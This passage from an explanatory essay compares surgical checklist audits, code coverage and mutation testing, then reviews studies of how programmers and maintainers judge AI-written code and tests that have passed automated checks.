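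Incentives can make this worse. Turley and Brindle point out that the person who reports compliance in a routine audit is also on the team and may be under pressure to report a good figure. An Ontario surgeon told Gagliardi and colleagues that nurses "are biased to mark it complete", because otherwise a manager will ask why the operation went ahead. Some hospitals don't let staff leave items blank. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, software at Vanderbilt University Medical Center doesn't let staff continue documenting a case until they have ticked every time-out item, and compliance there is essentially 100%.

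A manager would see 100% recorded compliance whether every team were careful or every nurse ticked the boxes out of habit. The figure does show that staff know about the form and fill it in. Ranking hospitals by it could be worse than useless, because a hospital whose nurses leave a box blank when a check was skipped will rank below one whose nurses tick it anyway.

A compliance figure near 100% also leaves little variation to learn from. Periop Leader, a trade publication, reports a study of 591 operations that measured both adherence to the checklist and "fidelity", meaning purposeful completion of the items. Adherence was about 96% whether or not the operation had a delay, but fidelity was slightly lower in operations with a delay (77.1%) than in those without (80.5%).

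None of these studies tested whether managers investigated less because recorded compliance was high. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* warns that relying only on paper audits can leave hospitals unaware of serious safety problems, which is plausible. But the surgical studies are evidence that the records were unreliable. Unlike the audit experiment, they did not examine how a completed checklist affects someone's judgement.

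### Why did Ontario see so little benefit?

The obvious way to test whether the checklist works is to compare operations where teams really used it with those where they didn't. Ontario's data could not support that comparison because almost every hospital reported compliance of 98% or more. Researchers therefore could not tell whether the checklist didn't work or teams weren't using it, which is arguably the greatest harm done by the unreliable record.

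Critics' main explanation for the Ontario result is poor execution. Ontario did not require formal team training, and Urbach and colleagues accept that inadequate adherence may explain their result. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, excerpts an editorial reply by the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape. The numbers are consistent with poor execution. Deaths fell by about 47% in the eight-hospital study and by about 8% in Ontario. If the checklist had its full effect when teams used it properly and none otherwise, proper use in just under a fifth of Ontario's operations would produce that result, but so would a checklist that cut deaths by 8% everywhere.

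Studies that separate full from partial completion seem to support poor execution as the explanation. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with fully completed checklists, no lower for those with partly completed ones, and 57% higher for those whose checklists were not completed at all. Mayer, Sevdalis and Rout, in *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, found that staff at five UK hospitals fully completed the checklist in 62% of cases, and that the odds of a complication were over 40% lower in those cases.

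The Dutch figures probably overstate the checklist's effect, because teams are more likely to skip a checklist when a patient is doing badly, and such patients are more likely to die anyway. *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality* provides direct evidence of this. Of 5,145 checklists, staff recorded only 62 as incomplete, and for 17 of those they gave the patient's unstable condition as the reason. Urbach and colleagues also think this kind of selection explains much of the Dutch result.

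Others have objected that three months was too short. This objection is less convincing, because Haynes and colleagues started collecting data in the first week of checklist use and still found a large effect. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

Ontario's patients may have had less to gain from the checklist. About 61% of the procedures were outpatient, compared with about a tenth in the eight-hospital study, and a fifth were eye operations. Mayer and colleagues found no apparent benefit for low-risk patients. Even in the eight-hospital study, the fall in deaths at the richer sites, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant. However, low risk can't be the whole explanation, because the risk of death among Ontario's emergency patients did not fall significantly either, going from 4.51% to 4.12%.

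It's also possible that the checklist does little and that the early studies exaggerated its effect. Urbach and colleagues note that people may work more carefully when they know they are in a study, and that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. When they wrote, no randomised trial had shown a benefit. In 2015, Haugen and colleagues published a trial in two Norwegian hospitals that found fewer complications with the checklist, but no clear overall fall in deaths. Møller and colleagues also cite a 2018 review by Abbott and colleagues and a 2019 study by de Jager and colleagues as linking the checklist to better outcomes.

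The Ontario study is weaker evidence for "no effect" than its headline result suggests. Its confidence interval rules out a halving of deaths but not a reduction of up to a fifth. If the small fall it measured was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. On the combined evidence, the checklist more likely than not helps patients when teams stop and talk through it, though probably by much less than the 2009 results implied. Ontario's recorded compliance of 98% is very weak evidence of how often teams did so.

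Hospitals that set out to improve checklist use have reported much lower starting figures. Brown and colleagues raised use in Adelaide from 3.5% to 63% over five rounds of changes. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, reports that adherence at a children's hospital rose from 30% to 96% of operations in two years, after staff helped to adapt the checklist and the hospital clarified who should do what.

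## Code coverage as a measure of testing

The surgical records were unreliable because staff could tick a box for a conversation that never took place. Code coverage, the percentage of a program that runs during its tests, is a completeness metric without that weakness. A software tool records it automatically, so the figure is usually accurate. It is harder to establish how well an accurate figure indicates whether the program works.

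A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input. Most tests contain an assertion, which states what the result should be and makes the test fail if the program gives anything else. A program's tests together form its test suite. The simplest form of the metric is line coverage, which is almost the same as what researchers call statement coverage:

line coverage = (lines that run in at least one test ÷ all lines that could run) × 100%

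Branch coverage uses the same formula but counts the possible outcomes of each decision. An "if" statement has one branch for a true condition and one for a false condition, and the tests must run both to reach 100%.

### A fault at exactly 50

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 or more and charges 5 on smaller ones. A programmer writes this:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
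        return 0
    return 5
```

Suppose a function should make shipping free for orders of 50 or more and charge 5 otherwise, but the code makes it free only above 50. A customer who spends exactly 50 is wrongly charged 5. The programmer writes two tests, one asserting that an order of 60 ships free and the other that an order of 20 pays 5. Both pass. Together they run every line of the function and take both branches, so line coverage and branch coverage are both 100%.

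Coverage misses the fault because its denominator includes only the lines and branches that the programmer wrote, and none of them represents an order of exactly 50. The Detroit crew's Before Takeoff checklist similarly had no item for the flaps. The same two tests pass with 100% coverage whether or not the programmer corrects the condition. Full coverage is therefore no more likely with the correct code than with the faulty code, and its diagnostic value for this fault is 1.

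Now suppose the programmer deletes both assertions. The tests still call the function with 60 and 20, so coverage stays at 100%, but they no longer check the answer. They would pass even if the function charged every customer 500.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures whether tests fail when the code is wrong. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and runs the whole test suite on the altered copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the suite has caught the mutant. The tool then restores the code and repeats the process with a different change. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the suite catches.

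Here are four mutants of the shipping function, all made by changing its condition:

| New condition for free shipping | Order of 60 (should be free) | Order of 20 (should pay 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | pays 5 | free | caught |
| always | free | free | caught |
| never | pays 5 | pays 5 | caught |
| 50 or more | free | pays 5 | missed |

The suite catches three of the four mutants, a mutation score of 75%. Without the assertions, it would catch none. The mutant it misses is the correct program, so these tests pass whether the code follows the shop's actual rule or contains the programmer's mistake.

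A missed mutant is useful because it points to a specific case to check, here the shipping charge on an order of exactly 50. A programmer who looks up the shop's promise will write a test that expects free shipping, which will fail and expose the fault. But a programmer who takes the answer from the code will write a test that expects a charge of 5. This test passes, catches the fourth mutant and raises the mutation score to 100%. It also makes the fault harder to fix, because the test will fail when someone later corrects the condition. The mutation score is therefore a more demanding completeness metric than coverage, but it too can reach 100% when the code is wrong.

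Mutation testing is also slow, since the tool has to rerun tests for every mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could catch them, and people have to identify these by hand. For example, a loop that counts up by one and stops at 10 does the same thing if it stops at "10 or more". Coverage takes much less time and effort to measure, which helps explain why programmers use it more.

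### Covered code that no test checks

In real projects, tests run a good deal of code without checking it. In *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) looked for the most extreme cases in 14 open-source Java projects. They took each method (a named block of code, like the shipping function), deleted its contents or replaced them with a fixed answer, and reran the tests that covered it. If every test still passed, they called the method "pseudo-tested".

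A test can cover all of the code and still miss an error. For example, a test might add 6 to a total of zero and assert that the result is even. If the programmer forgets to write the code for adding, the total stays at zero, which is also even, and the test passes with 100% coverage.

In projects with unit tests, which each check one small piece of code, 11% of covered methods were pseudo-tested on average. In projects with system tests, which run the whole program, the average was 35%, and one project reached 71%. Niedermayr and colleagues conclude that coverage is a valid indicator for unit tests but not for system tests. That seems to overrate coverage for unit tests. Emptying a method is about the crudest fault possible, and a suite that detects it can still miss subtler ones. The two shipping tests, with their assertions in place, would pass this check.

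Other evidence suggests that assertions matter. In 2015, Zhang and Mesbah reported that the number of assertions in a suite correlates strongly with how many mutants it catches.

Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, measured coverage and mutation scores in popular JavaScript projects. Median statement coverage was 86.7% across 249 projects. In the 51 projects where they could run mutation testing, the median suite caught 36.5% of all mutants and 68.4% of the mutants in code the tests ran.

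These medians imply that around half of the mutants were in code that no test ran, which is surprising if coverage was near 87%. The 51 projects may have had lower coverage than the rest. The two figures may also be based on different sets of files. Jest, the testing tool these projects use, by default leaves any file that no test loads out of its coverage figure, so a project can report high coverage while whole files go untested.

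### Do suites with higher coverage catch more faults?

In the best-known study of this question, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes drew random suites from the developer-written tests of five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of each size, starting with three, ten and 30 tests and going up to 3,000 where the program had that many. They measured the coverage of each of the 31,000 suites and the share of mutants it caught.

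The reported correlations are Kendall correlations, which compare rankings. If the correlation is 0.8 and someone picks two test suites at random, the one with higher coverage will also catch more mutants about 90% of the time. With a correlation of zero, this happens half the time.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the test suites, the correlations between coverage and fault detection were between 0.79 and 0.95. Size alone could explain much of this, because a suite with more tests will usually run more code and catch more faults. When they compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell, typically to a low or moderate level. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful.

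Part of the correlation is also built in, because a suite can't catch a mutant in code it never runs. The researchers therefore also calculated the share of mutants each suite caught within the code it ran. On this measure, the correlations were generally low once they fixed suite size. For the database program HSQLDB, the correlation was negative (−0.35) even before they fixed size, because suites with higher coverage included tests that ran a lot of code but caught few of the mutants in it.

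The study has two relevant limitations. The researchers assumed that any mutant missed by a program's full suite was harmless, so they excluded up to 35% of the mutants in one program. Their random suites also rarely reached very high coverage, so the results provide little evidence about the difference between 90% and 100% coverage. Some earlier studies had found that coverage mattered mainly at the top of the range.

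### The argument over suite size

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) came to a more favorable conclusion in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They pointed out that developers seldom choose between several suites for one program and instead want to know whether the one they have is good enough. The researchers therefore compared hundreds of open-source projects, each with its own suite, and found that statement coverage predicted the mutation score better than branch coverage or more complicated measures did.

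The two results are compatible. Coverage in the second study ranged from almost zero to 100%, and a suite that runs 10% of a program will nearly always catch fewer mutants than one that runs 90%. Random suites of the same size from the same program differ much less in coverage. The projects in the second study were also small, with a median of about 700 lines, so it isn't clear that its result applies to large programs.

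Holmes and Gopinath later worked together on the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020), they and their colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't hold suite size fixed in this way. Programmers write tests to try out a new feature or to run code that no test has reached, and the number of tests follows from that. If aiming for coverage leads programmers to write more tests, and those tests catch more faults, fixing the number of tests removes part of the benefit researchers want to measure.

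They also object that when the outcome is whether a suite catches one particular fault, the correlation can be low even if the relationship is as close as it could be. For one real fault, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could catch it. A random tenth of the 6,068 will catch it 91% of the time, which leaves so little variation that the correlation can't exceed about 0.56. This is a strong objection to a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which found that mutation scores were only weakly related to real faults once suite size was fixed. It is a weaker objection to the 2014 study of 31,000 suites, because that study measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite caught.

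Chen and colleagues then used 231 real faults to compare suites built by adding only tests that increased coverage with random suites of the same size. The coverage-guided suites were more likely to catch the fault. But when the researchers cut down suites that caught a fault as far as possible without losing coverage, many no longer caught it. When they preserved mutation score instead, most of the reduced suites still caught the fault. Coverage therefore seems to be a good guide for choosing which test to add next, but less reliable for deciding when to stop adding tests.

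Whether suite size should be held constant depends on how the coverage figure will be used. A reviewer who sees only the figure for a finished suite can use whatever correlation exists, including the part that comes from size. A manager considering a coverage target needs to know what will happen when people try to raise the figure. The easiest way to raise it is to write tests without assertions, so a correlation among existing suites may not hold once the target is in place.

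A similar problem arises in testing neural networks, where some coverage metrics count how many of the network's units respond strongly to at least one input. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that, on one network, adding 5,000 ordinary images raised coverage from 58.5% to 64.5%, slightly more than adding 5,000 images designed to fool the network did. When they held the number of inputs fixed, such coverage generally did not correlate with the number of errors the inputs revealed.

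### Coverage and real defects

Mutants are artificial, so it matters whether well-covered code has fewer defects in use. In *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality*, Gren and Antinyan (2019) studied a telecommunications product with over two million lines of code. They selected 680 files that had either 0% or 100% unit-test coverage throughout a year of development, and counted the defects found after unit testing, including those customers reported.

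Files with full coverage had fewer defects, though several had more than one. The correlation with defects was only −0.17 for statement coverage and −0.19 for branch coverage. The researchers calculated that coverage explained about 3% to 4% of the variation in defects, and they concluded that the effect of unit testing on code quality is questionable.

The data don't support quite such a pessimistic reading. Most files had no defects, and in such data even a large benefit produces a small correlation. Suppose that 30% of the uncovered files and 13% of the covered files had one defect each. The covered files would then have less than half the risk of a defect, but the correlation, on the usual definition, would be exactly −0.17.

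However, the study can't show that coverage caused the difference, because the researchers did not adjust for file length or complexity. They relied instead on developers' accounts of how they chose what to test, which gave no sign that either factor played a part. On this evidence, files with full coverage probably have somewhat fewer defects, but full coverage clearly doesn't rule defects out.

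### Suites written by language models

Programmers now often have a language model write their tests, and researchers usually judge those tests by coverage. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) reviewed 16 such evaluations in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* Nearly all reported coverage, but only four measured whether the tests caught real bugs, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the earlier correlation studies on test suites written by models.

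The researchers gave 11 language models the buggy and fixed versions of 318 Java methods. The bugs were real ones that developers had fixed. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 settings. The models wrote 8,268 test suites containing 101,123 tests. A suite counted as catching the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

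The researchers then used three methods to calculate the correlation between coverage and the share of bugs caught. First, they pooled the suites from all the models, repeatedly drew random samples of 100 and compared the samples. Next, they did the same with suites from one model at a time. Finally, they averaged each setting's results and compared the 13 averages. The table gives the results for suites that the models wrote from the fixed code.

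| Type of coverage | All models pooled | Within one model | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.37 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Branch | 0.39 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.86 |

The number of tests in a suite made little difference to the correlation. When Zhao and colleagues compared the models using suites of exactly five or ten tests, it was still about 0.86 for branch coverage. They suggest this is because a model writes more tests for a method that needs more, whereas the earlier studies set the size of each suite arbitrarily.

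Coverage can be a good guide to how many bugs tests catch when comparing different models, but a poor one when comparing tests from the same model, because it varies for different reasons in the two comparisons. Suppose one model's tests run 90% of branches and catch half of the bugs, while another's run 75% and catch a third. Because both models worked on the same methods, the gap in coverage mostly reflects how good they are at writing tests. A model that is good at finding inputs to reach every branch is probably also good at choosing inputs that reveal bugs and working out the expected outputs.

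Samples from a single model reflect the same skill, so their coverage differs mainly because they contain different methods. Some methods, like the shipping function, are easy to cover but contain a hard-to-notice bug, so a sample with many of them would have high coverage but few caught bugs. Averaging over hundreds of methods also removes much of the random variation that hides the relationship in smaller samples.

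The figure of 0.86 comes from only 13 data points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.96. The points are also not fully independent, because two models appear twice. Still, even a value at the low end would make branch coverage moderately useful for comparing models.

A team could therefore reasonably consider branch coverage when choosing which model should write its tests, but coverage is little help to a reviewer deciding whether to accept one suite from a model the team already uses.

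### When the model starts from faulty code

All of these correlations come from test suites that the models wrote after seeing correct code. That fits regression testing, where the aim is to catch mistakes in later changes, but a reviewer of new code can't assume it is correct. When the models worked from the buggy versions, the correlation between coverage and catching the bug was weak in all three comparisons, including the one between models.

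A model that reads faulty code may mistake the fault for the intended behaviour. In one example, a method was supposed to report that two pieces of text were equal if they contained the same characters, even when the program stored them in different formats, but a buggy version reported such texts as different. A model wrote a test asserting that the two were equal when it saw the correct version, and a test asserting that they were not when it saw the buggy one.

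A model could make the same mistake with the shipping function. The condition "above 50" doesn't show what the shop promised, so a model given only that condition may well write a test that expects a shipping charge of 5 on an order of 50. That test would add to the evidence a reviewer sees in favour of the code, although whether programmers notice such an assertion is a separate question.

The study used models current in 2025 and gave them code without a description of what it was meant to do. Newer models might guess the intended behavior more often, and a written requirement would probably help any model. Neither would make coverage more informative about this kind of fault, because a test runs the same lines whether its expected answer is right or wrong.

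### What coverage can do in code review

At many companies, a colleague has to approve each change to a program before it is merged. *Code Coverage at Google* (Ivanković et al., 2019) describes how Google calculates coverage for each change and displays it during this review, so the reviewer can see which new lines the tests ran.

Showing reviewers the coverage of a change is more useful than showing them the coverage of the whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 lines and 90% coverage, and someone adds 20 lines with no tests. The change has 0% coverage, but the program's coverage only falls to 89.8%, which few reviewers would notice.

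*Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) found that in 27 Java libraries, tests covered a smaller share of the error-handling code than of the code as a whole. High overall coverage can therefore hide untested error-handling code, which runs only when something has already gone wrong.

Google also uses mutation testing in code review. Its tool plants mutants only in lines that the tests cover, and shows the reviewer some of the mutants that the tests miss. Chen and colleagues found that a similar approach, choosing tests first for coverage and then for catching mutants, worked best of those they compared. A missed mutant also shows the reviewer a particular mistake that the tests would let through, which a coverage percentage can't do.

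The case for treating low coverage as a warning is mostly logical, since a test can't catch a fault in a line it doesn't run. Suppose the programmer drops the test for an order of 20. Two of the three lines in the shipping function still run, so coverage falls to 67%. The line that no longer runs is the one that charges the customer, and it could contain any amount without a test failing. The reviewer therefore knows to ask for a test that runs that line. When a line has run, the reviewer knows only that a test had a chance to catch a fault there. How good that chance was depends on the test's inputs and assertions.

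Inozemtseva and Holmes draw the same distinction, and the later studies don't contradict it. A reviewer should usually ask why coverage is low, though low coverage isn't always a problem, since some code is too trivial to be worth testing. When coverage is high, the reviewer can go straight to asking whether the tests check the right things.

Little is known about whether reviewers use it that way. The studies above compare coverage with faults, but none measured how a coverage figure affects a reviewer's judgement. The disclosure-checklist experiment measured judgement but not correctness. Researchers could measure both for coverage by giving programmers the same faulty change and the same tests, showing some of them a coverage figure of 100%, and counting how many in each group find the fault. No such experiment seems to have been published.

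Most of the evidence that people rely too much on coverage is opinion. Gren and Antinyan remark that people in industry feel safer when unit-test coverage is high. A leading developer at one of the companies they studied feared that some colleagues wrote unit tests for "the feeling of that they did all that was needed". Fujita and colleagues say that developers often use coverage to judge how complete their tests are. These remarks make overreliance plausible, but they don't show how often it happens or whether it leads anyone to accept faulty code.

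The closest experimental evidence comes from a 2013 study of people writing tests. Fraser and colleagues gave some developers a tool that generates tests to maximise coverage. Coverage rose considerably, but developers with the tool found no more bugs than those without it.

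## Programmers reviewing agent code that has passed its checks

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language, edits a program's files and often runs the tests. The programmer who made the request then decides whether to accept the result, usually with a message on the screen that the checks have passed. A pass means more than a coverage figure because the code has to give the expected answers, not merely run. But a pass is still a completeness metric, because it shows only that the code met every check on a list, and the list may leave out a requirement, as the two shipping tests left out an order of exactly 50.

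In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what programmers do after such a message. They gave 36 people a coding agent whose work was sometimes wrong in ways the checks didn't catch.

### Six tasks with an unreliable agent

Of the 36 participants, 23 rated their own Python skills as intermediate, six as beginner and seven as advanced. Each used the agent to write six short functions, such as one that merges overlapping class times in a room. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own inputs, ask the agent questions and reopen the list of requirements. Before they could hand over a function, it had to pass a set of checks whose contents they could not see. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

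Each participant was given six tasks, in two rounds of three. Each round had one task where the agent's first version was correct, one where it failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem, and one where it contained a silent defect, an error that none of the checks revealed. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the second round.

One participant did nothing on the last silent-defect task, which left 71 attempts. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 vs. 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 vs. 3.94 in the second). It's hard to say what rating would have been justified on a five-point scale, but a rating that barely differs between right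 and wrong code is of little use in deciding what to check again.

Correct code and silently defective code were equally common in the experiment, and both always passed the checks. When the agent's first version passed, there was therefore an even chance that it was wrong. Participants could not have known this at the start, and someone used to a more reliable agent would reasonably have expected fewer faults. Their confidence might have been more justified in their ordinary work.

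### Where the reviews stopped

In the billing task, the agent had to work out what each member of a club owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. Its code passed the checks but ignored refunds as well as cancelled charges. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it immediately, because the balance should be zero.

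Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 reviews got towards a test of this kind.

| Stage of review | All 71 tasks | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required pass | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
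| Fixed the defect after these steps | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed the defect by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Participants relied on the pass alone in only six of the 43 failures. In 23, they did some generic checking, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what for. In five, they examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In two further tasks, participants skipped the targeted tests and fixed the defect by reading and editing the code.

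The hardest step seems to have been thinking of the right thing to test. When participants saw evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. One participant who succeeded had noticed that "the supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior" and tested it. Another participant, who had run some test cases as well as the checks, said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

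The first row of the table also shows how an audit of reviewers can mislead. A manager who recorded only whether reviewers did any extra checking would have seen almost no change, from about 92% in the first round to 91% in the second, while the share of defects the reviewers fixed nearly doubled.

Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, and participants fixed 9 of its 12 silent defects. In the hardest, the class-times task, they fixed one of 12. The agent's code for that task merged classes that were only back to back, so one ending at 10:00 and one starting at 10:00 became a single class. The shipping function had the same sort of boundary fault. Participants spent longer on the class-times task than on billing (8.7 minutes against 6.1 on average) and were still fairly confident afterwards (4.08 against 4.50). Because results varied so much between tasks, the overall rate of 39% reflects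 these six faults more than how often programmers miss silent defects in general.

### Slower reviews and a second round

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. When they caught it, they also went without typing for a larger share of the time (62% against 43%), which is consistent with stopping to read and think. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent reviewing.

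Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they caught. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough.

Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of this improvement, and so may the results they saw between rounds. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap". This suggests that people can review better when they have reason to be suspicious, although their confidence hardly changed (4.17 in the first round, 4.09 in the second). The suspicion might not last in a job where most passing code is fine.

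Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom recalled that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it", so they looked at what happened after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One interpretation is that a failure makes people more careful, but a single success is enough to undo the effect.

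There is little evidence for that interpretation. The 11 tasks came from six people, and participants overall did about as well on silent defects that came after a visible failure in the same round (40%) as on those that came before it (39%). The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since 12 and 1 successes make 13 of 35 (37%), while 40% implies 14. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, the difference is no longer significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14). Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive and say that larger studies should vary the timing of failures independently.

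### What the pass itself did

No group in this experiment reviewed the same defective code without being shown that it had passed its checks. The tasks with visible failures can't be used as the comparison, because their faults were cruder (one function returned nothing) and a comment explained them. Some participants would probably have missed the back-to-back classes whatever the screen showed, so nobody can tell from these results how many of the 43 failures the pass caused. An experiment like the one suggested for coverage figures, with a passing message in place of the 100%, could measure this.

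The experiment shows that a disclaimer was not enough. Participants knew the checks were basic, just as Skitka's students knew their monitor was fallible, but they still left most of the silent defects unfixed. Beginners were most at risk. They fixed 17% of their silent defects, while intermediate programmers fixed 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

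### Why experienced developers rely on tests

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers identified four rules of thumb that developers used to review finished work, including treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

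The developers who relied on tests had practical reasons. Agents produce a great deal of code, and reading it takes longer than reading one's own. One developer had a "very surface level" understanding of code an agent had written. Each time a developer asks for a correction, the agent may also change something else, so the developer has to start the whole review again. Test results are much quicker to read, and a failing test shows the developer where to look. One interviewee had the agent run the tests and report the results, which saves more time but means that the agent supplies both the code and the evidence that it works.

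Another interviewee went further. This developer argued that nobody needs to read the code at all if people take full responsibility for the tests and make sure they capture everything the product's designers want. When requirements change, people would update the tests and let the agent regenerate the program.

Other interviewees worked differently. One read and approved every line because colleagues on a larger system depend on somebody knowing exactly how the code works. Another reviewed an agent's changes to existing software more strictly than a person's.

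The interviews can't show how common reliance on tests is, and Dhanorkar and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to test. The researchers recorded what developers said about their reviews but didn't measure how many faults the developers missed.

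### Can programmers tell a wrong test from a right one?

The argument for not reading the code assumes that people can review the tests reliably. When a language model also writes the tests, a reviewer has to notice when an assertion checks for the wrong result, such as a shipping charge on an order of exactly 50.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion about its result written by a language model. They had to assume that the function worked and decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

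Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no lower when they judged wrongly. They took an average of 123 seconds when they spotted an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

The widest gap was on a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Judgements were right 92% of the time for the correct assertion but only 10% of the time for the incorrect one. The incorrect assertion looks plausible but requires the result to keep duplicates from the first list. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1].

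These programmers' approval is therefore weak evidence that an assertion is correct. They approved 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones, so they were about 1.45 times as likely to approve a correct assertion as an incorrect one. If half the assertions are wrong, approval raises the chance that an assertion is correct from 50% to 59%.

Written explanations of the assertions did not help overall, and vague ones that left out part of what an assertion required may have done harm. Accuracy was 54% with vague explanations and 63% with none, a difference the researchers treat as anecdotal, but confidence was significantly higher with the vague explanations (4.25 against 3.99). Programming experience made no detectable difference, unlike in the experiment with the coding agent.

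In a follow-up, ten developers each talked through their reasoning on five functions. When they thought an assertion was wrong, they often worked out an example that would break it, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* may have had a similar problem. A passing result gives no cause for suspicion, and people rarely seem to look for an input that would expose a fault unless they already suspect one.

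The researchers had planned to study explanations and did not expect the gap between correct and incorrect assertions, so the gap needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. Results also varied by function. The pattern reversed for a function that deals with matching brackets, where 82% of judgements were right for the incorrect assertion and only 18% for the correct one. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may well be harder to spot. Since all the functions were short, people would probably find assertions about larger programs harder to judge.

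### Passing code that maintainers would reject

The research organisation METR has compared test results with the verdicts of maintainers, the people who run an open-source project and decide which proposed changes (pull requests) to merge into it. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects.

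The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR scaled up the acceptance rates for the AI changes to allow for this strictness. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed their checks. Some rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem.

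These maintainers knew that the changes had passed an automated grader based on tests, but not whether a person or an AI had written them. They still rejected many of the changes, which is some evidence against the worry that a pass makes every reviewer less careful. They knew their projects well, and METR paid a bonus for reviews that their peers rated as high quality, which gave them a reason to look closely. But METR had no comparison group of maintainers who didn't know the test results, so these maintainers might have rejected even more changes if they hadn't known about the passes.

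METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what AI models can do. The models had a single attempt, with no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have overtaken. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark around the same problem. The benchmark grades changes on both tests the agent can't see and criteria written by maintainers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that "even today's most capable models struggle" with it, so the gap probably persists in models newer than those METR tested.

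An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gives more detail on what was wrong. METR staff reviewed 15 changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made to two large projects, four of which had passed the tests written by the projects' developers. None of the 15 was ready to merge. Of the four that passed, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. Both projects had high standards, and METR notes that many other projects have lower ones.

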